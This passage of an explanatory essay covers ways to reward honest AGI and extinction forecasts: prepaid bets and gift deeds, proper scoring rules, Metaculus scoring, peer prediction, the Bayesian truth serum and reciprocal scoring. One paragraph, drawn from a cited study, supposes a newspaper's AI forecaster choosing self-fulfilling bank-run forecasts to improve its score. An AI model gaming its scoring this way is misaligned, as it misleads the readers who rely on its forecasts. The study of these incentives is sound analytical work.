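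After Grilo's bet became public, several people offered Colbourn similar ones. One would have staked between $1,000 and $10,000 if the debt was secured by a building or another asset that is hard to sell quickly. Colbourn was willing to pledge a house, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court would probably not enforce the contract. Another commenter warned that the law might treat the arrangement as gambling, or as a mortgage with an illegally high interest rate. Colbourn also considered having a third party hold the money, and using an automatic contract that holds cryptocurrency. Yudkowsky's objection applies to both, and most strongly to the automatic contract, because the believer has to deposit much more than he owes in case the cryptocurrency's price falls. Colbourn preferred to rely on his reputation, though he accepted that he could not expect strangers to do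 so.

A gift may be easier to enforce than a wager. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes one such arrangement. bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US at Colbourn's request. Colbourn separately promised to pay bruce, or a charity of bruce's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Each payment is due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive at the time. bruce shared the template because he thought doubts about enforcement were discouraging other people, but he stressed that it guaranteed nothing.

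The two payments amount to interest of about 21% a year, nearly the same as in Grilo's bet. If the risk of catastrophe is constant and money earns 5%, Colbourn breaks even at about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe by January 2028. The billion-person threshold makes the deed slightly better for him than a bet on extinction, since he would owe nothing after a disaster that killed most people but not all. Paying in two parts helps the donor, who will know long before the second payment is due whether Colbourn made the first.

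bruce also suggested stating the debt in shares of an S&P 500 fund instead of cash. This would remove most of the uncertainty about interest rates. A believer who receives one share and must return k shares breaks even when the chance of doom is 1 − 1/k, whatever the stock market does, so a promise to return five shares for every three has an implied probability of 40%. The risk for the believer is an AI boom that humanity survives. If share prices rose tenfold, Colbourn would owe ten times as much in cash for having been right about AI's power and wrong about its danger.

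### Bets on earlier events and on policies

A believer can also bet on a milestone they expect to happen while money still has its ordinary uses. Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones were of this kind. A bet could also be about the trend reported by METR, which measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete half the time. If the believer expects a few years to pass between the milestone and any upheaval, v is close to 1, and neither side has to lend the other money.

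Bets on early events are less closely connected to the original claim about AGI. When someone suggested betting on the METR trend to a sceptic who was looking for a bet on AGI, the sceptic replied that the trend had practically no bearing on AGI. Believers can make the same complaint about milestones that sceptics choose. A bet on an early event tests a forecaster's view of AGI only if both sides agree beforehand how much the event would change their minds.

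The value of money can also depend on the outcome of a bet on government policy. Suppose a believer gives humanity an 80% chance of survival if a moratorium on new data centres passes and 40% if it doesn't, and she values money only if she survives. A dollar is then worth twice as much to her if the moratorium passes, because she is twice as likely to be alive to spend it. If she thinks it has a 20% chance of passing, she bets as if the chance were (0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1), or about 33%.

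She might therefore make bets that look reckless to someone who does not know her views on extinction. In principle, an observer could infer from these bets how much she thinks the moratorium would help, but only if they already knew how likely she thinks Congress is to pass it, because the bets do not reveal the two beliefs separately.

The calculation also changes if a campaigner wants to spend the money on reducing the risk rather than on herself. A commenter on this proposal argued that money would do the most good when a policy only just passed or only just failed, because the danger would be over after an overwhelming victory and nothing would help after a hopeless defeat. The campaigner may not know which situation a given vote would leave her in, so she can't tell which side of the bet to take.

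### Donating the winnings after superintelligence

Grilo also offered an ordinary bet, with payment afterwards, to people who expect superintelligence soon. He would pay $10,000, in January 2025 dollars, if a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the arrival of superintelligent AI resolved by the end of 2028. Otherwise, the other person would pay him the same amount. For someone who planned to donate any winnings, he thought the terms would be fair if their median date for the question resolving was the end of 2028, both sides were equally likely to pay if they lost, and a donation would do as much good in either outcome.

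He added the last condition after Kokotajlo objected to an earlier version. Kokotajlo valued a dollar much less after superintelligence was announced than before, perhaps by orders of magnitude. He compared the offer to a bet on nuclear war that pays out just after the government has told everyone to take shelter. He argued that by the time Metaculus recognised superintelligence, people would already have made most of the important decisions about AI safety. He concluded that no bet along those lines could be rational for both of them.

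Grilo agreed that a rich society would value extra consumption less, but he doubted that this applied to donations. He argued that charitable funders should move money from less effective uses to more effective ones until the last dollar does equal good everywhere, including in worlds with and without superintelligence. He thought anyone who believed funders had failed to do this should say which decisions the large funders were getting wrong. He considered the Cuban missile crisis a better comparison than nuclear war, because people could still prevent the damage during the crisis.

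Kokotajlo has the stronger argument here. A funder can move money between years by saving or borrowing, but can move it from a future with superintelligence to one without it only through bets, insurance or investments that pay out in just one of them. Few charities do much of this. So even a well-run charitable sector could have far more money than it can use in one outcome and far too little in the other. Grilo's argument works better against the claim that donations would become completely useless, which he called an extreme view and Kokotajlo did not hold.

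The offer has practical problems too. Believers may doubt that anyone will pay them after superintelligence arrives, whereas sceptics who win would collect in a fairly normal world. Superintelligence could also exist by 2027 without Metaculus recognising it until 2030, and a believer who had forecast it accurately would then lose the bet.

Grilo said he was open to a later deadline to compensate for such differences. Someone who values money after superintelligence at a fraction v of its value otherwise should accept an even-money bet only if their credence that superintelligence will arrive by the deadline is at least 1 / (1 + v). This threshold is 91% if v is a tenth and 99% if v is a hundredth. A forecaster with a wide range of dates may not reach either figure for any deadline this century. Scott Alexander, for instance, gives a 25% chance that even AGI arrives after 2045 or never, so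 if v is a tenth, he could sincerely refuse an even-money bet on any deadline up to that year.

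## Proper scoring rules for AGI forecasts

A bet shows only whether someone's credence is above or below the bet's implied probability, and it needs an opponent who disagrees. Under a scoring rule, each forecaster states an exact probability and needs no opponent, so a sponsor can score one forecaster alone or a hundred who all agree. Once the outcome is clear, a formula known in advance combines the probability and the outcome into a score, which the sponsor can convert into money.

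*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually hold. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse expected score.

### Why honesty gives the best score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the quadratic rule in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. A forecaster who states a probability q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. Someone with a credence of p therefore expects a penalty of

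p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) depends only on how uncertain she is, so she can't reduce it by choosing a different q. The term (q − p)² is what misstating her credence adds to her expected penalty. It is zero only when q equals p, so she minimizes her expected penalty by stating her actual credence.

A forecaster might believe that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 but say 60%. If a sponsor has promised her $100 minus $100 times the penalty, she would receive $84 on average for saying 20% and $68 for saying 60%. The exaggeration would cost her $100 × (0.6 − 0.2)², or $16. Small misstatements cost almost nothing. Rounding 18% to 20%, as Scott Alexander does, would cost four cents.

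The quadratic rule amounts to a long series of bets at different prices, whereas a public challenge to bet offers only one. It is like being offered 100 tickets that each pay $2 if AGI arrives by the deadline, priced at 2 cents, 4 cents and so on up to $2. A forecaster who says 60% buys the 60 cheapest. If her credence is actually 20%, each ticket is worth 40 cents to her, so she should stop after the first 20. She overpays for the other 40 by about $16 in total.

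Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a simpler formula that rewards exaggeration, in which forecasters earn the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone with a credence of 60% would average 0.52 points (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) by saying 60%, but 0.60 by saying 100%. Forecasters do best by saying 100% whenever their credence is above 50%, and 0% whenever it is below. A newspaper that ranked pundits this way would encourage them to sound certain, whatever they privately thought.

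The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who reports probability q of AGI therefore scores ln q if AGI arrives and ln(1 − q) if it does not. A perfect score is zero and all others are negative. A forecaster who believes 20% but reports 60% lowers their expected score from −0.50 to −0.84.

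The logarithmic and quadratic rules differ most when a forecast is close to 0% or 100%. If AGI arrives after a sceptic gave it a 1% chance, the sceptic's logarithmic score is −4.6, compared with −6.9 for a forecast of 0.1%. The quadratic penalty rises only from 0.98 to 0.998. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because it wants good forecasts of unlikely events with large consequences.

A scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest beforehand, but a single score cannot show afterwards whether they were. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029, everyone who said 60% receives $64, whether or not they believed it. Over hundreds of questions, someone who habitually exaggerated would score noticeably worse than an honest forecaster with the same information, but AGI's arrival provides very few independent questions.

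### Scoring a date

When a forecaster gives a single year, the scoring formula determines which year she should choose. Hossain and Okui (2010) note in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* that a penalty equal to the squared error leads people to report their mean, while a penalty equal to the distance from the true value leads them to report their median. A distance penalty would therefore give Alexander a reason to say 2034, his median, rather than 2031, the year of his most likely scenario. The sponsor would also have to assign a year, such as 2100, to "never". That choice wouldn't affect his median, but it could move his mean by decades.

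Scoring a whole distribution avoids this problem. A sponsor can treat a timeline as a series of yes-or-no questions (AGI by the end of 2027, by the end of 2028, and so on) and add up the quadratic penalties. With ever shorter intervals, the sum becomes the continuous ranked probability score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) describes as strictly proper. If F(s) is the stated probability that AGI arrives by time s, and it actually arrives at time t, the penalty is

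∫₀ᵗ F(s)² ds + ∫ₜ^∞ (1 − F(s))² ds.

The first integral grows with the probability she put on dates that were too early, and the second with the probability she put on dates that were too late. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability density she gave the actual date.

### Scoring before AGI has arrived

Both versions require an arrival date, and a sponsor may not want to wait for one. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Statisticians call the survivors' data right-censored. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) explains that with such data, we know only that the event had not happened up to a certain time.

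*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) reduces the forecast to what an observer could have seen by the time of scoring and applies an ordinary scoring rule to the result. In a review at the end of 2028, a forecaster's probabilities for 2029 and later would merge into a single probability of "not yet".

The table shows how that would work for two invented forecasts published on January 1, 2027. One has its median in 2027 and gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of that year and 85% by the end of 2028. The other has its median in 2040 and gives 4% and 10% for the same dates. The scores are penalties, so lower numbers are better. The quadratic columns add the penalties for the two year-end questions.

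| By the end of 2028 | Quadratic, 2027 forecast | Quadratic, 2040 forecast | Logarithmic, 2027 forecast | Logarithmic, 2040 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 1.08 | 0.01 | 1.90 | 0.11 |
| AGI arrived during 2028 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 1.39 | 2.81 |
| AGI arrived during 2027 | 0.18 | 1.73 | 0.51 | 3.22 |

If AGI has not arrived, the 2027 forecaster's quadratic penalty is 0.60² + 0.85², or 1.08. Her logarithmic penalty is −ln 0.15, or 1.90, because she gave a 15% chance to AGI arriving later or never. The 2040 forecaster gave that outcome 90%, six times as much. An observer who had found the two forecasts equally credible should now favour the later one by 6 to 1. This is substantial evidence about accuracy, but the 2027 forecaster may have been sincere.

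The review covers only two years of each timeline. Someone who also gave 4% and 10% but had a median of 2100 would get the same score as the 2040 forecaster. Jonkers and colleagues prove more generally that even a strictly proper rule can identify a distribution only over the period in which someone might still be observing. A payment at the end of 2028 therefore gives nobody a reason to be honest about the 2030s, and the sponsor has to keep scoring after 2028 to test claims about that decade.

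Leaving forecasts unscored until AGI arrives would give forecasters a strong incentive to misstate their beliefs. Suppose the sponsor pays at the end of 2028 only if AGI has arrived by then. The 2040 forecaster gives it a 4% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 6% chance in 2028. Her report affects her payment only if AGI arrives in one of those years, so her best report is 40% for 2027 and 60% for 2028. She would therefore report that AGI was certain to arrive within two years while believing that the chance was 10%.

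Jonkers and colleagues also warn against using a forecast to fill in the missing dates for its own evaluation. In their simulations, scores calculated that way sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true distribution.

Their method assumes that, given other known facts, the time at which observation stops is unrelated to when the event would have happened. A review date that the sponsor fixes in advance satisfies this condition, but the condition fails if approaching AGI causes an upheaval that shuts the sponsor down. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models* (2021) relies on a similar condition for a logarithmic rule that covers several possible kinds of event. A sponsor could therefore also ask for the probability of AGI's rival events, which could include a war or a permanent ban on AI research.

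### Resolution, survival and outside interests

The proof that honesty maximises a forecaster's expected score assumes that she will receive her score whatever happens and that a judge will settle the question correctly. Neither assumption is safe for AGI forecasts. Suppose she gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 but thinks that, if it arrives, there is a one-in-four chance the judge will fail to recognise it in time. Her best answer is then 45%. This is her honest forecast of the ruling, but readers who take it as her credence in AGI by 2030 will be wrong.

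Scoring rules work better for conditional timelines. Alexander's forecast assumes no international pause on research, so a sponsor could cancel the question if a pause occurs. His answer would then affect his payment only if there is no pause, so he would do best to state his probability of AGI under that condition. This fails if his answer affects whether governments agree to a pause.

Cancellation distorts the answer if it is more likely in one outcome than in the other. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance, and thinks that if it arrives there is a 40% chance that she or the sponsor will not be around for the payment. If payment is certain without AGI, there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives and she is paid, and a 50% chance that it does not arrive and she is paid. Her best answer is therefore 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%. Expecting money to be worth less after AGI would also lower her answer.

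If a forecaster is paid for an extinction forecast only afterwards, she has no reason to state a probability above 0%, because she can collect only if humanity survives. A sponsor could adapt the prepaid bet by paying her $100 × (2q − q²) immediately, where q is the probability she states, and asking for $200 × q back if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, she again does best by stating her credence. If she says 20%, she receives $36 and might have to repay $40. At 60%, she receives $84 and might have to repay $120. Like a prepaid bet, this works only if she can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere and can be trusted to repay.

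The forecaster must also have no other interest in the outcome or in how people receive her answer. Hossain and Okui cite a 1995 proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that no scoring rule can reveal a person's probability if she has a stake in the event and the sponsor doesn't fully know her preferences. Scoring rules therefore can't exactly measure the probabilities that most people who work at AI companies assign to AGI.

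### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prominent forecast of AGI might bring AGI forward by attracting investment, or delay it by alarming governments. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that affect what they predict. The paper counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it.

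One of their examples is a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money when the forecast is high, and each of three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, would turn out to be right if published. Under the quadratic rule, the expected penalty is 0.24 at 60% but only 0.09 at 10% or 90%. A forecaster who cares about the score therefore prefers 10% or 90% to 60%, even though publishing 90% makes a run very likely.

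When a forecast can influence the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score usually isn't honest. Imagine an investor so influential that every 10 points she adds to her stated chance of AGI by 2030 raise the true chance by 2 points. If she says 30%, the true chance will be 30%, so her forecast is honest. But she can expect a slightly better score if she says about 23%, because this lowers the true chance to just under 29% and makes the outcome easier to predict. Her expected penalty falls from 0.210 to 0.207, although she understates her belief by more than five points.

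Oesterheld and colleagues found errors of this size in simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen effects, where the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the forecaster's actual belief was 0.10. For yes-or-no questions, they designed scoring rules that make the error as small as a sponsor likes, if the sponsor knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. These rules are impractical because they reward accuracy vastly more near some probabilities than near others. A human forecaster might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes, and a timeline that spreads probability over many years has far more than three.

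A scoring rule can give forecasters a reason to make an event easier to predict, but few people who publish AGI timelines have enough influence to do so. The incentive has almost no effect on an ordinary blogger's forecast. It matters mainly for the heads of large AI companies and for forecasts that governments use. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several forecasters compete for a fixed total score, so that one forecaster's gain is another's loss. Making the event easier to predict then also helps a forecaster's rivals, which removes much of the reason to do it.

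### Risk and payment by lottery

The dollar figures for the quadratic rule also assume that a forecaster values every dollar equally. A risk-averse forecaster accepts less expected money for a more even result, which she can get by moving her answer towards 50%. If the $100 were all the money she had, and a dollar were worth half as much to her when she was twice as rich, she would report about 70% when her credence was 80%. With savings of $100,000, she would move her answer by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

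Hossain and Okui remove the problem by rewarding forecasters with chances to win a prize. Once the outcome is known, the sponsor draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the forecaster wins if her quadratic penalty is below it. Her chance of winning is therefore one minus the penalty. Someone who believes 20% has an 84% chance of winning if she reports 20% and a 68% chance if she reports 60%. She prefers the larger chance however she feels about risk, because only two payments are possible.

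They compared the lottery with direct payment in an experiment with 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students knew how many of the 100 balls in an urn were of each colour, and reported the chance that a ball drawn at random would be a certain colour. After ten practice rounds, they played one paid round under each scheme. The root-mean-square error was about 10 percentage points with the lottery and 13 with direct payment. Risk-averse students moved towards 50% under direct payment but not under the lottery. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, tested each scheme on a different group and found similar results.

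The lottery worked better than direct payment, but many people may still have misreported under it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this with students at the University of Pittsburgh in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn. Participants knew the chance of red and first had to report it, with an $8 prize at stake. An honest answer required no skill, so Danz and colleagues counted any other number as false.

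About 60 people took part in each version of the experiment. All of them read that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of winning, but the versions differed in how much they revealed about the odds.

| What participants learned about the incentives | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
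| A short description of the procedure as well | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The chance of winning for every possible answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Detailed information nearly doubled the rate of false reports. The false reports were off by an average of 17 points, and more of them moved towards 50% than towards the nearer extreme. In another version, participants found out their chances only after each round, and the rate of false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull towards 50%.

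The odds may explain this. When the true chance was 80%, an honest answer gave an 84% chance of winning, while saying 70% gave 83% and saying 60% gave 80%. Saying 50% gave a 75% chance whichever urn the computer had chosen, and some participants wrote afterwards that they had done so for safety. When Danz and colleagues offered 162 people the same choices as plain lottery tickets, without asking for a probability, most failed to choose the ticket with the best overall chance. Explaining the incentives of the ordinary quadratic rule also increased false reports, from 25.6% to 39.2%.

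These students had no audience to impress, so a paid AGI forecast can differ from the forecaster's credence without any posturing. Someone who believes 20% but says 35% to play safe would look more excited about AI than she is. A sponsor can reduce the problem by truthfully telling forecasters that honesty is best and leaving out the payment table, but they then have to take the sponsor's word for it. People who forecast regularly may respond to the odds differently from students playing for $8.

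### How Metaculus scores AGI questions

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic rule. For yes-or-no questions, its Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat 50%, and ranges from −897 to +99.9 because forecasts must stay between 0.1% and 99.9%. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening expects about +28 points for forecasting 20% and −20 for forecasting 60%.

For date questions, the score depends on the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual day. Metaculus adds a small uniform amount to every forecast so a surprising date doesn't produce an extreme penalty. If the event falls before or after the question's range of dates, Metaculus scores only the total probability the forecaster placed on that side of the range.

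Metaculus' main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), closes on December 24, 2199. In August 2025, the median forecast was July 2032, with a 25% chance of a date before late November 2027 and a 25% chance of one after December 2041. Among other things, the system must pass a demanding Turing test and be able to assemble a complicated model car using a robot. A forecaster who thinks of AGI as software alone could therefore sincerely enter a much later date than the one she gives in interviews.

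Metaculus averages each person's score over the whole time the question is due to stay open, so a forecast counts for as long as it stands. If the event happens early, the remaining time scores zero. This rule removes a reason to exaggerate the chance of an early event, though it can look unfair to people who were right. Suppose AGI can arrive only at the end of the first year of a two-year question, and a forecaster gives it a 30% chance. If Metaculus averaged only over the time before the question resolved, her first-year forecast would make up her entire score if AGI arrived but only half of it otherwise. Her best first-year answer would be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%.

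On the main AGI question, the zeros remove most of the reward. If the question resolved in July 2032, it would have been open for about 12 of its 179 years. The best possible Baseline score for a date question is +183, so even a perfect forecast in place since the first day would earn only about 12 points. Someone who joined in January 2027 could earn at most about 6. The rule is still proper, but a forecaster has very little to lose by entering a date she does not believe. Questions with closer deadlines give her a stronger incentive to report what she believes.

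Metaculus also calculates a Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a person's logarithmic score and everyone else's. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, much like the competition that *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes. A good Peer score doesn't prove that someone holds an independent view, because the site's combined forecast beats most individuals and anyone can copy it once it is public. For this reason, Metaculus initially hides the combined forecast on many tournament questions.

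In Metaculus tournaments, each person's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. Squaring favours gambles, because an even chance of 20 points or none has the same average as a certain 10, but the average of the squares is 200 rather than 100. Metaculus considers the scheme essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, because luck then largely cancels out. The outcomes of AGI questions tend to be correlated, so in a tournament made up mostly of them, a forecaster could increase her expected prize by overstating her view on all of them. Metaculus can limit this by giving less weight to closely correlated questions.

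## Rewarding honest answers before the outcome is known

If a sponsor pays forecasters only once AGI arrives, they might wait decades for the money, or never get it. Few forecasters would let such a distant payment change what they say today. Economists have designed schemes that pay people much sooner by comparing their answers with other people's instead of with the outcome.

### Peer prediction

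In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed a scheme of this kind for product reviews, where a product's true quality may never be known. They noted that it also suits outcomes too far in the future to motivate anyone now.

Paying reviewers to agree with each other does not ensure honest reviews. In one example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of customers and a bad one pleases 45%. A disappointed customer should conclude that the product is probably bad, but she still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next customer was pleased. If she is paid for matching the next review, she will say that she was pleased.

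Their alternative, peer prediction, has three steps:

1. Each customer reports whether she was pleased.
2. The sponsor calculates from her report how likely another customer is to report being pleased. The answer is 71% if she says she was pleased and 54% if she says she was disappointed.
3. The sponsor scores that probability with a proper scoring rule, using the other customer's actual report as the outcome.

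The disappointed customer believes the chance is 54%, so she wants the sponsor to use that figure. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects −0.69 points if she answers honestly and −0.75 if she pretends she was pleased.

For AGI, the equivalent of a customer's experience is private evidence, such as how well an unreleased model performs. A sponsor could ask employees of AI companies whether their recent work had made them expect AGI sooner. But the sponsor would need to know how often employees see encouraging results both when AGI is close and when it is not. A review site can estimate such figures from thousands of past ratings, but there are no past arrivals of AGI to learn from.

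Honesty is also only one of the possible equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that no individual can gain by leaving. If every customer says "pleased" regardless of her experience, each scores −0.34 (the logarithm of 0.71), which is higher than the average of −0.63 when everyone is honest. A customer who alone said "disappointed" would score −0.62, so she would have no reason to switch.

Miller and colleagues suggest funding each customer's payment from another's, so that the group as a whole can't profit from colluding. But the group doesn't lose money by lying either, so members who had some other reason to lie could still do so. The sponsor can also raise the payments to outweigh a conflict of interest. In the example, honesty is worth only 0.06 points more than lying, so offsetting a $1,000 benefit from a false report would take more than $15,000 a point. Even then, this works only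 if the customer expects the others to be honest.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT published a scheme that does not require the sponsor to know these probabilities. The Bayesian truth serum asks each person two questions: what their own answer is, and what share of the other respondents will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be "surprisingly common", or more common than respondents predicted on average. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share. (The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them.)

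Suppose a sponsor asks many AI researchers whether they expect AGI by the end of 2030. They all start out thinking that either 60% or 20% of researchers privately expect it, and that the two cases are equally likely. A researcher who expects AGI by then should treat her own opinion as evidence that it is common. By Bayes' rule, she raises the chance of the 60% case to three in four and predicts that 50% of researchers will say yes. A researcher who doesn't expect it predicts 33%.

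If the true share is 60%, the average prediction is about 42.5%, so "yes" is surprisingly common. If the true share is 20%, the average prediction is about 36%, so "yes" is surprisingly rare.

| Answer | Score if 60% expect AGI by 2030 | Score if 20% expect it |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.34 | −0.59 |
| "No" | −0.34 | +0.24 |

A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 thinks the first column is three times as likely as the second, so she expects to average +0.11 by saying yes and −0.19 by saying no. Her colleague who does not expect AGI by then expects to average +0.05 by saying no and −0.28 by saying yes, so both do best by answering truthfully. A second score, based on the logarithmic rule, gives them a reason to predict honestly too.

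The proof assumes many respondents who start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and who expect each other to answer honestly. The last assumption is the hardest to defend when respondents are accused of posturing. A researcher who thinks that colleagues will hide their doubts, and that most people will underestimate how many do so, can expect to score better by hiding his own. If everyone says yes and predicts that everyone else will, the actual and predicted shares are equal and everyone scores zero. When the sponsor gives the two scores equal weight, scores always add up to zero across the whole group, so honest respondents average no more than a group that lies unanimously.

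### Tests of the truth serum

The best-known test concerned misconduct in psychology. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec e-mailed an anonymous survey to 5,964 academic psychologists at American universities, and 2,155 responded. The survey asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. The researchers promised one group a donation to a charity of each respondent's choice and said that its size would depend on how truthful the respondent's answers were, as measured by the serum. They promised the control group a donation without that condition.

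| Practice | Admitted, control group | Admitted, truth serum group |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as if predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Failing to report all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |

The increases for stopping early and for claiming to have predicted a result are too large to be due to chance, even after allowing for the ten comparisons. The share who admitted to falsifying data nearly tripled, but so few people admitted it that the difference could be due to chance. The serum tended to have more effect on practices that respondents found harder to defend, which they had the most reason to lie about.

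The psychologists saw a statement that the scoring system rewarded truth-telling and a link to Prelec's article in *Science*, but not the formula. The experiment therefore mainly shows how people answer when they believe a promise that honesty will be rewarded. The students in Danz and colleagues' experiment also reported more honestly when they knew less about the odds. Nobody could check whether the extra admissions were true, although few people would invent misconduct to increase a donation.

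Weaver and Prelec (2013) could check whether people answered honestly, because they asked which brand names and scientific terms people recognised and included some that did not exist. People whose pay depended on the Bayesian truth serum claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than control groups did, even when they could also earn money by exaggerating. This overclaiming is closer to posturing than what the misconduct survey measured, but the participants answered privately, while an executive who publishes a date for AGI does so in front of investors and staff.

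### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a simpler method for forecasting questions that nobody can settle. The sponsor recruits people with good forecasting records, splits them into two separate groups, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and be honest, a forecaster's best guess about the truth is also her best guess about that median. Alexander pointed out in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that the accurate answer is the natural one to coordinate on only if forecasters expect one another to aim for it.

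Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three people who must forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. The lazy answer is zero, a quick web search suggests 100 million, and serious research suggests 500 million. If they win a prize only when all three give the same number, any of the three numbers is an equilibrium. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the research, the other two must do it too to match her.

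This solution works only if the prize requires everyone to agree. The version recommended for real tournaments instead pays people by their distance from a median, and one conscientious person can't move the median of an eleven-person group if the other ten are lazy.

Their first experiment tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Each group had five prizes of $100. The prizes went to the people closest to the actual outcomes in one group, to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) in another, and to people drawn at random in the control group. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

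| Group | Error of central estimates | Error of full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on central estimates and slightly worse on full ranges, and both beat the control group. But participants under reciprocal scoring were trying to match superforecasters who had a strong incentive to be accurate. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, which arrived within four weeks. With AGI, the reference group would have no such incentive, and many of its members would have public positions to protect.

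In a second study, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, the median forecast of deaths in 2021 was too low, at about 110,000. The actual number had reached 317,000 by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the average difference at 15%.

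Under this scheme, a forecaster can have a good reason to give an answer she doesn't believe. If she gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance but expects the other group's median to be 50%, her best answer is 50%. Similarly, an employee who knows a secret result inside an AI company earns more by ignoring it, because outsiders can't find it however many of them there are. An obscure article is still worth taking into account. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it.

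### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes, tried to persuade each other, and predicted one another's estimates. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts.

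In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. People who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, and their own forecasts were extreme for the distant future but not for the next few years.

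This pattern might suggest that people exaggerate when nobody can soon prove them wrong. It also fits sincere belief, because someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. Even if the distant forecasts were biased, the forecasters may have deceived themselves.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. If skill at predicting people's views carries over to predicting events, that is a reason to trust the lower estimates. But people often assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose views are close to the median has an advantage in predicting others' views, whether or not the median is right.

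### Self-resolving markets

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) tried to make the reference answer better informed. Forecasters in their market arrive one at a time and see all earlier forecasts before adding their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid according to how far they moved the forecast towards the final one.

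If the forecast before hers was q₀, a forecaster says q, and the market closes at f, she earns

f × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

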